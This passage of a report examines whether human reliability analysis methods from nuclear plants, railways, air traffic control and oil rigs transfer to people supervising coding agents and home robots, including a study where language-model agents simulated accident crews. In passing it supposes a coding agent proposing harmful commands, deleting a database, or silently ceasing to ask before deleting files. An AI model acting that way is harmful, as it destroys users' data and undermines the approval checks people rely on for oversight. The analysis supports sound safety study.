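Reporting a range shows this uncertainty. If only the probability of early pouring is uncertain by a factor of ten, the expected failures range from 0.00063 to 0.00459 per task. If all three probabilities could be ten times too high or too low, the range is 0.0001 to 0.0099. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more formal version that lets experts state vague or partial beliefs instead of a single probability. A wide range is still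 useful if all of it falls on one side of the developers' limit.

Developers should test severe deviations however rare they are. Zhao treats reliability as separate from safety, because a system can fail very rarely and still do intolerable harm when it does. If a person who reaches across the robot's arm could break a wrist, the developers should test that case and fix any failure, even if they estimate that it happens once in 10,000 cups of coffee. The estimate can still help them choose between fixes, such as slowing the arm for every cup or stopping it only when a hand comes near.

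## Do reliability methods from nuclear and process plants transfer to human-AI teams?

Reliability methods from nuclear and process plants transfer only partly, and their numerical error rates transfer worst. Analysts can reuse the methods for breaking a task into steps and naming what might go wrong at each one. Shaping factors such as time pressure also carry over, but the existing lists omit much of what matters with an AI partner.

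### What control-room methods take for granted

THERP and SPAR-H were developed around nuclear control rooms. *Retrospective Application of Human Reliability Analysis for Oil and Gas Incidents* (Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) lists ways that oil rigs differ from nuclear plants: their control rooms, processes, technology, hazards and safety culture, and how closely written procedures specify the work. A kitchen or a programmer's desk differs from a nuclear plant much more than an oil rig does.

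| Assumption | Nuclear control room | Person at home with the milk-fetching robot | Programmer supervising a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Licensed crews practise in simulators | Anyone in the household, including guests | Skilled at programming, but perhaps new to supervising agents |
| Written procedures | Cover most foreseeable events | A recipe at most | The programmer makes up requests along the way |
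| A known plant | Engineers have modelled its systems | Every kitchen is different | Every project is different, and nobody may know all the code |
| Stable equipment | Changes are rare and come with training | An update can change the robot overnight | The agent changes with each new model, and its replies vary |
| Defined failure events | A risk model lists the actions that matter | Nobody has listed them | Some are obvious, such as deleting a database, but others emerge later |

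The last assumption is easy to overlook. A nuclear plant's risk model specifies which failures the analyst should quantify, such as a crew not starting emergency cooling in time. Boring and colleagues explain that SPAR-H could be brief because those models had already defined the events. Without such a model, the analyst has to decide what a failure is. For example, if a programmer accepts faulty code and an automatic test catches the fault ten minutes later, the analyst could count an error, an error with recovery, or nothing, and each choice gives a different probability.

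The assumptions hold for some parts of work with AI. A robot's emergency stop button is simple and rarely changes, and a company may have a written checklist for releasing software that an agent wrote. Control-room methods should work better in these cases than on open-ended requests.

### Approving a command without reading it

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Suppose a programmer approves a command without reading it, and it deletes the wrong folder. To estimate the probability of this error with HEART, an analyst first has to match it to one of nine generic task types. *A Comparative Risk Assessment of Remote Control Locomotive Operations* (Reinach, Fadden and colleagues, 2006) lists the nominal error probabilities for seven of these types, and six of those seven could fit.

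| Generic task type, shortened | Nominal error probability | Why it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a system whose support tool gives accurate information about its state | 0.00002 | The agent displays the exact command |
| Completely familiar, well-designed routine task, with time to correct failures | 0.0004 | The programmer approves dozens of commands a day |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 | Clicking takes a second |
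| Fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | The programmer isn't reading |
| Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | Judging the command properly takes expertise |
| Totally unfamiliar task done at speed, with no idea of the consequences | 0.55 | A beginner doesn't know what the command does |

The highest value is 27,500 times the lowest. An analyst could rule out some types, such as the first, if the agent's description of the command is unreliable. "Scant attention" is probably the best match, but it describes the error itself, so an analyst who picks it has already assumed much of the answer. The next best match, the rapid routine task, has a value 4.5 times lower.

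The error-producing conditions widen the range again. At full effect, time pressure multiplies the 0.09 by 11, raising it to 0.99. Boredom multiplies it by only about 1.4, according to Bell and Williams, raising it to 0.13. Both conditions might apply to a programmer clicking through approvals late on a Friday.

HEART also gives a single probability for an event that depends on several. A programmer misses a harmful command if they don't read it, or if they read it and fail to see the harm:

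chance of missing it = share not read + share read × chance of missing it when reading

If the programmer approves 60% of commands unread and misses 20% of the harmful ones among the rest, the chance of approving a harmful command is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The closest nominal value in HEART is 0.55, for a totally unfamiliar task, which poorly describes someone who reviews commands all day. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, the programmer will approve a harmful one about once in 1,470 commands. That rate depends largely on how often the agent proposes harmful commands, and the agent's record also affects how much the programmer reads.

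### HEART in the railway yard

Reinach and colleagues had a similar problem when American railways introduced remote-control locomotives, which an operator drives from the ground using a control box worn on a vest. In the study, this let a crew of two do the work of a conventional crew of three, and the researchers wanted to know whether it led to more errors. They judged that tables of error rates from nuclear plants had little overlap with these tasks, so they tried HEART, which is meant to suit any industry.

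Two railway employees, one at each of two sites, assessed 11 scenarios for each of two ways of working. They chose the same generic task type in only 8 of the 22. Their error probabilities were within a factor of ten of each other in 10 of the 21 cases both completed. In one remote-control scenario, one employee's choices gave a probability of 0.001 and the other's gave 1. The two never used 14 of the 39 available error-producing conditions. Neither employee's results showed which way of working was more prone to error.

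Reinach and colleagues concluded that HEART may be inappropriate for railway yards. Two assessors are too few to settle that, and both were railway employees without a background in reliability analysis. Trained analysts might have agreed more often. But a robotics company that tried HEART on its own product would probably also use assessors who know the work better than they know reliability analysis.

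The researchers also asked 14 employees to estimate the probabilities directly, seven for each way of working. Those estimates varied widely too, though they tended to be higher for remote control. Bell and Williams note that another group tailored HEART for the rail industry in 2012.

### New base rates for air traffic control

Gibson and Kirwan's *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases* describes Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), a method for air traffic control that keeps HEART's formula but replaces its task types and base rates. Where they could, CARA's developers averaged error rates from experiments, simulations and an existing database for each task type. Four of the 13 base rates were still placeholders when the paper appeared.

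| CARA task type | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Responding to a unique and trusted signal that a controller can both see and hear | 0.0004 |
| Searching a display that contains some confusable information | 0.005 |
| Responding to a visual change on a display | 0.13 |
| Noticing an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 |

These types are more useful for AI partners than HEART's because they show what a designer could change. Controllers are about 325 times as likely to miss an ordinary visual change as a unique, trusted alarm that they can also hear. Because of this difference, the analysts in one of the safety cases considered a dedicated alarm for the control tower. A coding agent's approval request is neither unique nor a trusted sign of danger, because most requests are harmless. The agent could reserve a different signal for commands it can't undo.

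CARA's developers took the multipliers for its shaping factors from older methods, mainly to save time. CARA and HEART both use a multiplier of 11 for time pressure, so this agreement is not independent confirmation of the value. The multiplier for having to unlearn a technique and apply an opposite one is 24 in CARA and 6 in HEART.

Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA in three safety cases, with 27 assessments in total. In one, they compared it with HEART, and the two methods' results were generally within a factor of ten of each other. They point out that this comparison was not a reliability study. It also did not count controllers' actual errors, so the two methods could agree and both be wrong.

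### Petroleum and ships

Interest in HRA grew in the oil industry after the 2010 Macondo blowout, which killed 11 people and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Norwegian researchers and their partners adapted SPAR-H into a method called Petro-HRA. They set the starting error probability at 0.01 for all tasks, a value SPAR-H uses only for diagnosis. They dropped two shaping factors, fitness for duty and work processes, and added three: teamwork, the physical working environment, and attitudes to safety, work and management support.

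IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project* lists seven steps for Petro-HRA, which include defining the scenario, visiting the site and identifying possible errors before calculating anything. Developers of home robots would need these steps too, since they also lack a plant-style risk model.

But they should restore fitness for duty as a factor. Boring and colleagues explain that analysts almost never assume in advance that rig workers will be unfit, because safety rules forbid unfit people from working. Nobody screens people in their own kitchens, where they may be exhausted, drunk or on strong medication, and someone with dementia may have the robot because they are unwell.

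Boring and colleagues tried Petro-HRA on the Macondo blowout itself. They split the human part into failing to notice that oil and gas were entering the well and failing to respond in time. For the response, they rated six factors as strongly negative. The formula then gives

0.01 × 50 × 25 × 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 ≈ 78 million

The method caps this at 1, which means certain failure. The factors were clearly bad that night, but a formula whose result needs such a large correction provides no evidence of how they combine.

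Boring and colleagues estimate that an analyst working before the accident would probably have put the probability of failing to notice at 0.01 and of failing to respond at 0.1. Most of the difference between these estimates and those made afterward comes from knowing what happened. Hindsight is likely to affect analyses of AI agents in the same way. After an agent deletes a company's database, any analyst can see that the programmer was rushed, the warning was vague and nobody had agreed who would check.

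*Lessons learned from applying a new HRA method for the petroleum industry* (Taylor, Øie and Gould, 2020) describes nuclear methods as "not directly transferrable" to petroleum and calls Petro-HRA a significant step forward. For a later update, Petro-HRA's developers reviewed ten technical reports and interviewed users, which helps establish whether analysts can apply the method but not whether its probabilities match observed error rates. *Adapting Human Reliability Analysis from Nuclear Power to Oil and Gas Applications* adds that existing methods may not be sensitive enough to extensive digital controls. This concern also applies to human-AI teams, since an AI agent is a much bigger change than a digital control panel.

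Uncrewed ships are closer to human-AI teams than plants are, because an operator on shore supervises or steers a vessel that may partly steer itself. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* combines CREAM with expert judgement and gives a human reliability of 0.888 for remote control, or about one failure in nine. Expert judgement is not precise enough to justify three decimal places.

In healthcare, researchers have used HEART to analyse data-entry errors in radiotherapy, as Bell and Williams report, though such use doesn't test its numbers.

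### Categories, factors and rates

Error categories transfer best. An analyst needs only a description of the task to apply categories such as "step omitted" or "wrong object", and SHERPA's lists, written for industrial plants, also helped people predict errors in cockpits and at vending machines. HEART's task types transfer less well because they combine the action with the person's training, attention and equipment, so the railway employees had to judge all of these at once.

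The list of shaping factors also transfers fairly well. Time pressure, inexperience and poor displays matter in a kitchen as they do in a control room. The sizes of their effects are less certain, as the multipliers of 6 and 24 for unlearning a technique show. A developer can use the list to choose which conditions to vary in tests without trusting any multiplier.

The error rates need the most caution. CARA's come mostly from air traffic controllers doing particular tasks, and EMBRACE's come from Korean reactor operators. Either set could serve as a first guess for a similar action, such as pressing one of two buttons, but neither includes anything like judging a program that an AI system has just written.

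### Simulated crews and real accidents

Researchers have also started to use AI within reliability analysis. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that detect errors as they happen or estimate an operator's fatigue from wearable sensors. It concludes that combining AI with models of human thinking markedly improves predictions, but that scarce data, opaque algorithms and reliance on expert judgement still limit the field. In these uses, AI monitors the operator or helps the analyst. A coding agent raises a different problem because its own errors create many of the opportunities for human error.

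*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used three language-model agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, to simulate a control-room team in the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Each agent had a prompt describing its expertise, duties, rank and habits under stress, such as deferring to a superior. The simulation ran in rounds, each covering about ten minutes of the accident for Three Mile Island and about two for Chernobyl. In each round, the program told the agents what the plant had done at that point in the real accident, and the agents then spoke in order of rank.

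Another language model scored each finished conversation. Xiao and colleagues compared the scores with accident investigations, not with live crews. The table gives averages for the 23 usable runs of Three Mile Island and the 19 of Chernobyl.

| Measure | Three Mile Island: simulated | Three Mile Island: record | Chernobyl: simulated | Chernobyl: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the right diagnosis or action | 134 minutes | 138 minutes | Never | Never |
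| Doubts suppressed | 100% | About 100% | 100% | About 100% |
| Pressure from the top passed down the ranks | 48% of runs | Yes | 100% of runs | Yes |
| Incorrect procedural decisions | 37% | About 36% | 36% | 0–15% |

A run passed if it met all the criteria for its accident, and 10 runs of each accident passed. Every failure came from the last measure, which ranged from 0% to 100% between runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model and suggest giving it explicit rules.

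The close match on timing is much less impressive than it looks, because a hidden moderator kept the agents close to history. After each round, the moderator, another language model, checked whether the agents had behaved like the real operators at that stage, and secretly told any that had strayed to change course. In both accidents, it intervened most often to stop agents from giving up the wrong diagnosis for a better one. In pilot runs without it, the agents worked out the problem much too early. DeepSeek had probably also been trained on accounts of both accidents, and the agents had the real operators' names.

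The simulation's agreement with these accidents therefore provides very little evidence about human-AI teams. No person took part in the simulation, and no agent played an AI system. Both crews also failed, so the comparison can't show whether the simulation would distinguish a crew that fails from one that copes.

The pilot runs are more relevant. Without intervention, language models playing people reached the right answer too quickly, much as simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. A simulated programmer might notice an agent's error that a real programmer would miss, making the agent look safer than it is.

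The Halden simulator runs would make a better test, because crews failed much more often in the harder version of an accident than in the easier one. If simulated crews reproduced that difference without a moderator, researchers could replace one simulated operator with an AI assistant and compare the results with those of real crews who had the same assistant.

### Factors that an AI partner adds

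At least three conditions need more attention with an AI partner than the older methods give them. One is trust, which CARA lists as a shaping factor ("trust in system") but gives no multiplier. Adding one multiplier wouldn't be enough, because more trust makes a person more likely to approve a bad command and less likely to reject a good one. An analyst needs a separate rate for each error.

The AI system's behaviour may also change. Suppose a coding agent has always asked before deleting files, and an update stops it from asking. A programmer who relies on being asked now makes an error by doing what was safe last week. The closest factor in the older methods is the need to unlearn a technique, but those methods assume somebody has told the person about the change.

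The third condition is an unclear division of roles. A control-room crew knows who reads the procedure and who operates the valves. If the kitchen robot sometimes stirs the coffee, the person and the robot may each leave the stirring to the other. CARA has multipliers of 10 for poor team coordination and for poor handovers between shifts, but these apply to people who can ask one another what they have done.

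To give these factors rates, researchers have to count opportunities as well as errors.

| Factor | Opportunity | Error | Comparison that gives a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user sees a harmful proposal | The user approves it | An agent with a good record and one with a poor record |
| Changed behaviour | The AI system acts differently from before | The user relies on the old behaviour | The first week after an update and later weeks |
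| Unclear roles | Either partner could do a step | Neither does it, or both do | Roles left open and roles agreed beforehand |

Suppose nobody stirs the coffee in 10 of 500 tasks when the person and the robot haven't agreed who stirs, and in 2 of 500 when they have. The error rate is 5 times higher without an agreement, but with so few errors the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 23. That result is enough to justify agreeing on roles, but it is too imprecise to publish a multiplier of 5 in a handbook.

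Researchers should also record how many people and agents are on the team, because an error rate from one arrangement may be wrong for others. In Overcooked, one person usually plays with one agent, while the scientist in the X-ray experiments directed several agents. In a family that shares a kitchen robot, several people use one agent, and one person may start the coffee and another finish it.

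Some of this counting is easy with coding agents, because their logs can record what the agent proposed, what the programmer approved and how long the decision took. A programmer who approves a 20-line command after half a second can't have read it. But logs from ordinary work seldom record which approved commands were harmful, so researchers would have to plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands and block them after approval.

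An experiment needs roughly 200 planted errors in each condition to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, and more if each participant sees many of them. If 1 command in 100 is bad, participants must together review 20,000 commands per condition. Making 1 in 5 bad cuts this to 1,000, but participants will soon expect bad commands and read more carefully than they would at work. Researchers could plant errors at several frequencies, such as 1 in 5, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, and measure how much the miss rate rises as bad commands become rarer.
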